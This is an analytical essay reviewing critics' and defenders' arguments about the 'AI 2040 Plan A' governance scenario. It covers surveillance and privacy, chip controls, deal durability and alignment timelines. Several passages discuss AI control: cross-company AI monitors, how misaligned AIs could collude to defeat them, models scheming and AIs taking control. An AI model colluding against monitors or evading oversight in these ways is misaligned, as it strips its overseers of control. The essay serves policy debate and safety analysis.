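The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, lets inspectors and the public see almost everything in data centres that train AI. Code, researchers' instructions to AIs and the AIs' written reasoning go into a database, and anyone can ask an AI to search it and write a report. The models' weights and some of the training data go into a second database that no human may read. Only about one megabyte of data a second may leave the site, which makes it hard to smuggle out a model's weights. Members of the public can also rent chips on the site and run experiments on unfinished models, just as the companies' own researchers do.

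Data centres that serve customers may run only approved models, and the rules depend on what the customer is doing. AIs that help to build robots or chips, or that do research relevant to engineered pandemics, must log everything they do. Guards carry the logs to the training sites for safety researchers to study. For other uses, from legal work to ordinary chat, companies may run AI without storing the conversation, which the industry calls zero data retention. However, only models behind the frontier may run with true zero data retention.

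Besides the shared ceiling and the Consortium's bans on particular methods, the plan limits the use of AI for AI research. AIs that do this research have to run inside the monitored training sites, and models sold to the public are supposed to be bad at it.

### Speech, searches and private conversations

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technology investor, wrote that the plan's main restrictions violate "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments" to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and prohibit unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz reprinted his remarks in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. Naam agreed that the plan's authors want to prevent authoritarian rule, but called their proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and said good intentions had led to such proposals for much of the twentieth century. He wants a private, decentralised society in which companies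 and governments check each other, and he favours third-party audits of AI companies.

Naam also said that, to change his mind, he would need evidence that AI could advance very fast, that people could lose control of it, and that it might plausibly act against them. He would also need a believable model of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which he thinks diminishing returns make improbable. Mowshowitz replied that good models already exist, that people who ask for such evidence tend to change their demands when they get it, and that the explosion in Plan A does not depend on software alone. He is right about Plan A, but Naam's request is more definite than he suggests, because researchers such as Cunningham can estimate whether AI progress has begun to accelerate by itself.

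Plan A restricts speech less than some of the alternatives. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post wanted governments to make spreading advanced AI research a serious crime, and cited American secrecy rules for military radar and nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that such a law would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and that restricting speech is generally bad, though he did not rule it out. Plan A does nearly the opposite by requiring companies to publish. American courts also limit the government's power to compel speech, but companies already have to publish their accounts and list the ingredients in food.

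The Fourth Amendment objection is more serious. Inspecting a chip factory is not much of a problem, because American courts already let officials inspect closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers, without a warrant. Reading people's conversations with AI is a much bigger intrusion. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nearly all AI would run in data centres where governments tap the cables and could read the traffic as plain text. In the scenario's 2030s, people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that read the traffic could watch its opponents at work.

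1a3orn, the post's pseudonymous author, thinks zero data retention would protect very little privacy. The plan caps AI with zero data retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. AI with a weaker, "probabilistic" version, which presumably means that companies keep only a sample of conversations, may use up to 100 million. AI with no such protection may use 100 billion. If companies used all of these allowances, only about a millionth of the computing power would have complete privacy, and about a thousandth would have the weaker kind. The share of conversations with complete privacy would be larger, because chatting with an older model takes little computing power, but people would still have to choose between privacy and the best AI.

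1a3orn also complains that nothing would make governments follow the privacy rules. America and China each have a strong reason to punish the other for a secret training run, but little reason to punish it for reading its own citizens' messages. A commenter on the post argued that any plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version without the safeguards, and that the governments carrying out the plan would prefer that version.

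One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of how it worked. The author conceded that Plan S could claim to be less frightening, and said Plan A would still work without the ban on open weights and with much more zero data retention. This is a large concession, because it makes two of the features critics most dislike inessential. But dropping the ban would carry a risk. When another commenter objected that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, the reply was that they probably would eventually, though better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

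Another participant asked whether the US government could already read every conversation with a commercial chatbot. A commenter answered that the government can make a company hand over stored conversations if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but that Plan A would give it access to the hardware. This matters because a company that receives an order can refuse and let a court decide. Under Plan A, courts could still require a warrant before anyone tapped the hardware, but an official who ignored the courts would no longer need the company's help.

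The same participant hoped that companies would compete on privacy, since the ceiling would stop them from competing on ability. European governments that trusted a European AI with state secrets would also have reason to check that the others weren't listening. 1a3orn doubted that Europe would offer such a service to foreigners, and preferred open weights, which let a small company run a model on servers it controls. He compared them to strong encryption, which few people use deliberately but which anyone who comes to fear surveillance can switch to.

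### Do existing laws already go this far?

Alexander mainly compares the controls to those on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and are inspected, and each sale goes into a database that every doctor in the state can read. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the rules. Alexander expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for burdensome regulation. He thinks it might raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30 per cent a year. These are rough guesses. His own first estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert he consulted suggested the 20th to the 95th.

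He also points to rules the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must identify their customers and their customers' customers, vouch for the buyers' physical security, and let an independent laboratory check each chip's performance. Alexander had barely heard of these rules, and as far as he knew, none of the people warning about Plan A had objected to them.

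Alexander's other examples concern ordinary people. His bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich. OpenAI employees already read worrying conversations, and about a dozen of them debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada, but the company decided not to. He argues that Plan A would improve matters because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, but he does not mention that this excludes the best models.

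Mowshowitz also compares Plan A's restrictions with income tax, the war on drugs, and the emergency measures of the world wars and Covid. He thinks American laws already violate the spirit of both amendments far more than Plan A would, and for worse reasons, yet America is not an authoritarian state. He would like to repeal many of these laws. He asks critics to compare Plan A's restrictions with the ones governments would impose if uncontrolled AI led to another pandemic.

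These comparisons work better for data centres than for home computers. For example, American export controls largely exempt consumer graphics chips, although some of them suit demanding AI work, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

| Existing practice | Does it resemble Plan A's rules for data centres? | Does it justify controls on chips that individuals own? |
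|---|---|---|
| Rules on addictive medicines | Yes, and chips are easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them | No; when people evade drug laws, police search homes and stop people in the street |
| January 2026 chip rules | Yes for identity and security checks, but they do not let officials read customers' conversations | No, they concern exports of advanced AI chips |
| Bank checks | Partly; banks watch payments, while a tap could reveal what people are thinking | No; a bank knows that someone bought a computer but not what it runs |
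| OpenAI's monitoring | Partly; a company reads the conversations and decides whether to call the police | No, OpenAI cannot see a model running on someone's own machine |
| Wartime and Covid measures | Yes in severity, but the deal is meant to last eleven years | Yes in severity, since lockdowns reached into people's homes, but those ended much sooner |

Alexander accepts that enforcing drug laws has done great harm, and mentions no-knock raids and the growth of drug cartels. He thinks chip rules would avoid this because they apply to a few large companies. That is a good answer as long as the rules continue to apply only to such companies.

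Readers of Alexander's essay worried most that the controls would extend to consumer devices. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do in secret. A hidden project might manage it if the world made far more consumer devices, so the plan has a rule for that case. Alexander suggests that governments might skip the rule if AI does not set off an economic boom. But he also estimates that consumer computing would reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s even without a boom, so the rule would probably take effect during the deal. Better training methods could bring the danger forward by reducing the number of devices a hidden project needs.

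One commenter, who had built a cheap home computer from old server parts, feared having to register such a machine or buy chips that block certain programs. Others asked how a chip could block AI training, since AI and computer graphics both consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers. A defender of the plan answered that AI chips are so specialised that training on graphics cards would cost about ten times as much. That cost difference may be enough for safety while models need huge data centres, but it offers less protection if much smaller machines can one day train a dangerous model.

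Another commenter predicted that chipmakers would design products just below any legal limit, and that regulators would respond by widening the rules until they covered nearly every computer. The first part of this has already happened. After America limited chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the government tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia has also tried to restrict how people use its consumer chips by slowing cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards in 2021, but by the following year miners had software that got around this.

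Alexander's claim that people already live in a surveillance state also failed to persuade commenters. One replied, "And that's a bad thing!" Existing intrusions show that chip inspections alone would not turn a free country into a dictatorship, but they don't justify adding more. Alexander's stronger argument is that critics should say which harms they expect. He says the ban on open weights would be a real loss of freedom, though he thinks companies might stop giving models away by 2030 anyway, when training one could cost $10 billion.

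### Krier's case against a central plan

Séb Krier, who prefers to deal with problems as they arise, described Plan A as a system in which "a cadre of elites" decides which research to permit, caps the world's compute and robots, and profits from the resulting shortage. He thought the plan fixed too much in advance, leaving too little room for trial and error, and came close to nationalising the AI companies. He also expected it to turn a race between companies into a more dangerous race between states.

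*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the plan has no central planner. Companies stay private, more of them reach the frontier, and a market in tradable permits determines who uses scarce chips. The plan would also give people ten more years of trial and error before superintelligence. The response adds that the president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model through export controls. A reader replied that a president who used those powers would lose a lot of political support and might lose in court, so Plan A would still make intervention easier.

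The first version of this response accused Krier of many misrepresentations. Readers complained that it treated disagreements as falsehoods, and two days later its authors softened the tone and removed two of the alleged misrepresentations, including the "cadre of elites" passage. One author also acknowledged that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly.

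Krier's description fits the plan's controls on new AI methods better than its chip permits. Governments set the total for chip permits, but companies decide how to use their share, as factories do with pollution permits. Officials have to judge each new method themselves, and could easily ban a useful one by mistake. One author admits that limits on algorithms are harder to leave to a market. Because America and China raise the limit together, no country could show that the others were too cautious by going faster.

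Plan A does allow a lot of experiment below the ceiling, where dozens of companies could try different safety methods and regulators could correct their rules. One reader said that people don't normally describe slowing a technology as a way to encourage trial and error. The case for the plan depends on AI being unusual, because people can learn from a failed product but may not survive a failed superintelligence. Krier's preference for muddling through makes more sense if most mistakes with AI can be reversed.

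### Who can use the off-switch?

Vitalik Buterin thought people paid too little attention to the differences between kinds of "pause buttons". Under mutually assured compute destruction, any of two to five powers could shut down most of the world's AI computing, but each would have little reason to abuse this power because it would destroy its own data centres too. Buterin preferred this to a system in which a few powers can cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves.

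Few of Plan A's everyday controls have this safeguard. A government loses nothing when it refuses a licence to an unfriendly company or reads an opponent's conversations. The off-switches might not have the safeguard either. If they can halt one data centre at a time, a president could use them against a single company. Controls on home computers would be even further from Buterin's ideal, because each government would enforce them on its own citizens.

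Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would ban open weights, which concentrates power, and drop the rule that spreads power by making companies publish their methods. Plan A predicts that if it were fully adopted, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035. A person who distrusted American AI could then use a foreign one. But Alexander notes that when the United States tells foreign companies to block American users, they always comply, and only people with some technical skill get around the block.

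The publication rule would make training records public, so outsiders could find the evidence if a government ordered a company to train a model with a secret loyalty to the president. The rule would not reveal that a government was reading people's conversations. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the plan hides customers' data from researchers and the public, so the inspectors would be among the few people able to report that abuse.

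## Would the extra time make superintelligence safe?

Plan A's controls are justified only if people use the years they gain to learn how to make superintelligence safe. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one of the plan's authors summed up the case for this in two claims. The first is that, with slow progress and open research, people can keep AI under control until it is about as good as the best human experts. Companies would have to show this in safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to run. The second is that researchers would then solve alignment within a couple of years.

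The author also said that the halt at expert level should last longer if alignment takes longer than claimed, and that governments should stop at a lower level if control would fail sooner than claimed. Both remedies work only if people notice the problem in time, and several critics doubt that they would.

### Soares expects a wrong answer

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In a statement that *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reprints, he called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen spelled out, "bar none". But he doubted that it would work as written.

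Soares expects people and AIs who work on alignment together to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that no method like today's can safely produce superintelligence and that people should back off, but he does not expect them to listen.

It is hard to test in advance whether an alignment method that works on expert-level AI will still work on far more capable AI. Researchers can check some methods by planting a hidden aim in a model and seeing whether the method finds it, but they cannot answer this question in the same way. A persuasive but mistaken theory could therefore pass every test available in 2038.

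The second part is about politics, and the scenario gives some reason to share his worry. By the late 2030s, governments have waited for years, and millions of AIs are offering a solution. A scientist who says "not yet" would be asking everyone to keep waiting without knowing for how long. "AI 2040: Plan A" says the halt should last as long as necessary, but a government under pressure might prefer the experts who say it can end.

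Soares values Plan A mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, the shutdown, which he thinks "has a shot". He can imagine humanity heeding the warnings and surviving if it is especially competent and lucky, so he does not consider an attempt at Plan A "completely fatal".

The switch would be easier than starting a shutdown from nothing, because inspectors would already be in the data centres. But the most convincing evidence would probably come from the most capable AIs, late in the plan, when the compute overhang would also be largest. Leaders who switched in 2037 would have to guard a far larger stock of chips than leaders who chose Plan S in 2029.

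### Decker and learning by doing

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, one of the critics Aventine listed, objects that people cannot make a technology safe by theorising about it before it exists. A commenter on the launch post similarly argued that it is hard to predict what a model ten times as powerful will be able to do, and much easier to solve problems "once you know what they are". They preferred to let the leading companies continue, with the government checking each new model before release.

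This objection is reasonable against a shutdown that begins now, but it mostly doesn't apply to Plan A because, as Larsen told Tabarrok, the long pause comes only after companies have built expert-level AI for researchers to study.

The objection does apply to the last step. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, so researchers would still have to reason from weaker systems to stronger ones. But Decker's principle also supports slowing down. If people can learn to make superintelligence safe only by building it, they will make their first mistakes with an actual superintelligence and may not survive them. The sensible response would be to move from expert level to superintelligence in small steps, studying each new system at length. The scenario does not do this, since its aligned AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover.

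### Could millions of experts work for years without building it?

LessWrong commenter Mitchell Porter does not believe the plan could hold AI at expert level. In the forum discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, he argued that millions or hundreds of millions of reasoning models could not work at the level of top human experts "without producing superintelligence long before" 2040. He would expect it within a few years of the plan's start.

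A defender of the plan asked who would produce superintelligence, since legal AI research would be open to inspection and a covert project would be short of chips. The group's modelling gives a covert project about a 10 per cent chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040.

Porter replied that he actually meant people would lose control once millions of very intelligent agents were "doing things", however much regulation and transparency there was. He compared the AIs to a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who would not stay within anyone's political order.

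The defender's figure concerns people who break the rules in secret, so it does not address Porter's worry about the AIs that people run legally. Those AIs might not need to build a superintelligence to take control, since they would already be doing most of the world's skilled work.

To guard against this, Plan A has AIs from different companies watch each other. Another commenter thought one rogue AI would struggle to get past them, because no single trick was likely to defeat every company's models. But the commenter acknowledged that the safeguard would fail if all the AIs in a data centre were misaligned, since they could plot together.

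How much safety the monitors add therefore depends on whether they share faults. If ten monitors each had an independent one in five chance of joining a plot, all ten would join about once in ten million cases. But if every company used the same training method, the chance that all ten would join could be nearly as high as the chance that the method was flawed. Research transparency makes shared faults more likely, because companies can copy each other's methods, but it also gives many more people a chance to find those faults.

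A critic in the launch discussion thought that control had probably already become impossible. To make control work, this critic would go back to before "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, and thought OpenAI's first series of them might have been the point of no return. Few people on either side hold so strong a view. If the critic is right, Plan S as its supporters usually describe it would also be too late, because it leaves existing models running.

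### A friendly reviewer's doubts about lie detectors

The blog Bayesian Investor published one of the most sympathetic reviews, which also appeared on LessWrong as *Plan A by AI 2040*. The reviewer largely endorses Plan A's advice and thinks the plan is much more realistic than most people believe, but lists many smaller doubts. The most important doubt is about lie detection.

In the scenario, lie detectors that work on both humans and AIs become reliable in 2037. They help people check whether an AI is aligned and make it hard for a government to cheat. The reviewer thinks the technology has about a 70 per cent chance of arriving in time. One of the plan's authors gave a similar figure in the launch discussion, about two in three, if AI stops at expert level. He or she put the chance at about 95 per cent with superintelligence, but that is not very reassuring because people need the detectors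 before they build superintelligence.

That author said that none of the social technologies in the 2037 chapter, including lie detectors, mattered much to whether Plan A was a good idea. But another reply from the authors' side cited lie detectors as one reason the scenario's governments can be confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The plan could probably still work without them, but governments would then be less sure that nobody was cheating when they had to hand over power.

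The reviewer also points out that even a perfect lie detector would pass an AI that sincerely but wrongly believed it shared human aims. It would also pass a research team of such AIs that had honestly agreed on a bad theory. This makes Soares's fear harder to dismiss, because what he fears could happen without any AI deceiving anyone.

The authors seem confident that the plan would produce many roughly equal AIs with different aims, but the reviewer is only about 70 per cent sure. If a few similar systems dominated instead, the monitors would be more likely to share those systems' faults.

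### How long would each deal hold?

Plans A and S both aim to give people more time. According to Lifland, the authors' preferred version of Plan S would halt AI progress for at least three to five years, then advance through expert-level AI to superintelligence much more slowly than Plan A would. Larsen lists conditions that different versions might set for resuming, such as progress on alignment, working lie detectors, uploaded human minds or more intelligent people.

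*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points to Raymond Arnold, who thinks the choice among these versions depends largely on how long a deal would hold. Arnold works for Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and whose staff helped make the scenario.

It is also the main reason Lifland gives for preferring Plan A. He puts the chance that a deal breaks down or becomes badly weakened at roughly 35 to 40 per cent within five years. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the authors' figure for ten years as roughly 48 per cent. Taken together, these estimates imply that most of the danger comes early. A deal that survived its first five years would have only about a 17 per cent chance of failing in the next five. If every later period of five years were as risky as the second, the odds would look like this:

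| Years since the deal began | Chance that it is still working |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 30 | 25% |
| 40 | 17% |

Anyone who wants a shutdown to last for decades therefore needs either a much more durable deal than the authors expect or a way to make the deal's collapse less dangerous.

Lifland argues that if the deal failed early, for example after three years, Plan A would have produced much more useful work than Plan S in the same time, because better AIs would have done a lot of alignment research and helped people make decisions. The Bayesian Investor reviewer makes a related point against Davidson's worry about a faster race, arguing that the danger of an intelligence explosion may depend less on its speed than on how much people know about alignment when it starts, and that Plan A should increase that knowledge.

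Lifland also guesses, though not confidently, that a shutdown would be less stable, because more capable AI could supply technology that strengthens the deal. He concedes that Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong, while under Plan A governments might mistakenly let AI advance too fast. If there were little risk of the deal failing, he would consider the two plans close, and Plan S might be better. Even then he would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangers.

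People who prefer Plan S answered that its rule is easy to state: nobody trains a new AI without very strong agreement that it is a good idea. Plan A requires officials to judge repeatedly whether a company's safety case is good enough, and nobody yet knows how to write regulations that separate good cases from bad ones. Some also doubted that the AIs of the 2030s would help much, because the work AI does well is not what holds alignment research back. This last point is the main disagreement. Stopping short of expert-level AIs wastes the extra time if they can make discoveries in alignment, but if they mostly produce more papers, Plan A adds danger for little gain. The mathematics that AI has produced since the launch supports Lifland's view, but alignment has no test equivalent to checking a proof.

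The simple rule might also be harder to enforce than it sounds. AI 2040: Plan A describes Plan S as a scenario in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold. The Bayesian Investor reviewer thinks that would take massive and intrusive surveillance, much of it done by AI, because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be so unclear. The reviewer expects only a short period between AI becoming good enough to enforce such a ban and the ban being too late to help.

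Plan A caps the number of robots, with permits costing around $200,000 each in 2032, and the reviewer expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead over America in robots, while America would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had. The reviewer would leave robots out of the main deal for a year or two. That would make the deal easier to sign, but it would postpone the dispute to the deal's early years, when Lifland thinks a deal is most likely to fail.

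### Taking the chip industry apart

A commenter on the launch post suggested that governments with enough political will for Plan A could make a collapse of the deal much less dangerous by destroying many of the existing AI chips, the factories, and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. They would also disperse the teams that know how to build those machines. The commenter thought that if the deal then failed, the world would need ten to twenty years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would leave time to revive the deal.

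One of the plan's authors answered that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried most about a covert project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would gain little advantage under Plan A, but in a world with hardly any other computers it might improve its methods ten- or a hundredfold by 2040. It might then be a few years from automating AI research while everyone else was still arguing about how to restart.

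The commenter was less worried about this, and put the chance that spies would find the project at more than 70 per cent. Chips also tend to wear out after about five years, as the commenter understood it, and the project could not buy new ones. Even if the project succeeded, its AI would have no large data centres to seize and no army of robots to command, whereas Plan A's world would have many of both. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the AI would need data centres and robots. It also assumes that governments would bomb a suspected site. Davidson has given reasons to doubt that they would carry out such threats under Plan A, though they would hesitate less in this case because they would no longer have a chip industry of their own to lose.

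The commenter also doubted that governments could slow progress in algorithms, which, unlike chips and factories, are not physical objects that officials can count. A short story by the commenter illustrates the problem. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and some academics feel that its model has become subtly more intelligent. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about a floating data centre harming fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. A month later there are signs that the models may be scheming, and the president has to threaten other leaders over a technical score while dealing with a war. The commenter thought such a system could at most halve the rate of progress.

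The published version of Plan S does not include any of this, and lets companies keep building data centres. Another commenter called that a mistake, because several more decades of better and cheaper chips would make the eventual race far faster. The commenter argued that a shutdown should reduce the number of chips and ban research into more efficient ones. Forethought published the same objection to Plan A's compute overhang, and it is at least as serious for a shutdown meant to last longer.

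Whether dismantling would work depends on how quickly someone could rebuild. One author called the idea promising and asked for an analysis of this question. The best evidence in the discussion was China's attempt to make its own EUV machine, which began around 2019. A team that included former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, reportedly finished a prototype in 2025, and the government hopes for working chips by 2028. If it meets that target, the effort will have taken about nine years, with state money, experienced staff and parts from an industry that still exists. Rebuilding after the industry was gone might take longer, or it might take less time if a country had secretly kept its engineers and blueprints.

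The cost would also be very high. The proposal's author first guessed that dismantling would cause a financial loss no more than twice the stock-market crash under Plan A. Someone replied that delaying enormous growth by a century would cost investors much more than delaying it by a decade, especially since Plan A allows rapid growth in the meantime. The author then estimated that the initial crash under Plan A would be 30 to 50 per cent as large as the one from dismantling, and said industry outcry would be a major obstacle to either plan.

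The two sides also disagree about what people would do with a long delay. The commenter who proposed dismantling expects the world to become more peaceful and democratic by default, and hopes that in 2126 America and China will be as friendly as France and Germany are now. France and Germany fought another world war before they became friendly. Others would use the time to make people more intelligent through genetic engineering, so that wiser successors could decide about superintelligence. One of these commenters thought humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

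One of the plan's authors replied that intelligence alone might not help, since many of the people racing to build superintelligence are very clever. The author also thought that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence was almost impossible within 30 years and would take at least 40 even if everything moved quickly. By the table's odds, a deal would have about a one in six chance of still working by then. Using the time this way would therefore require either dismantling the chip industry or making a far more durable agreement than the authors think governments can make.
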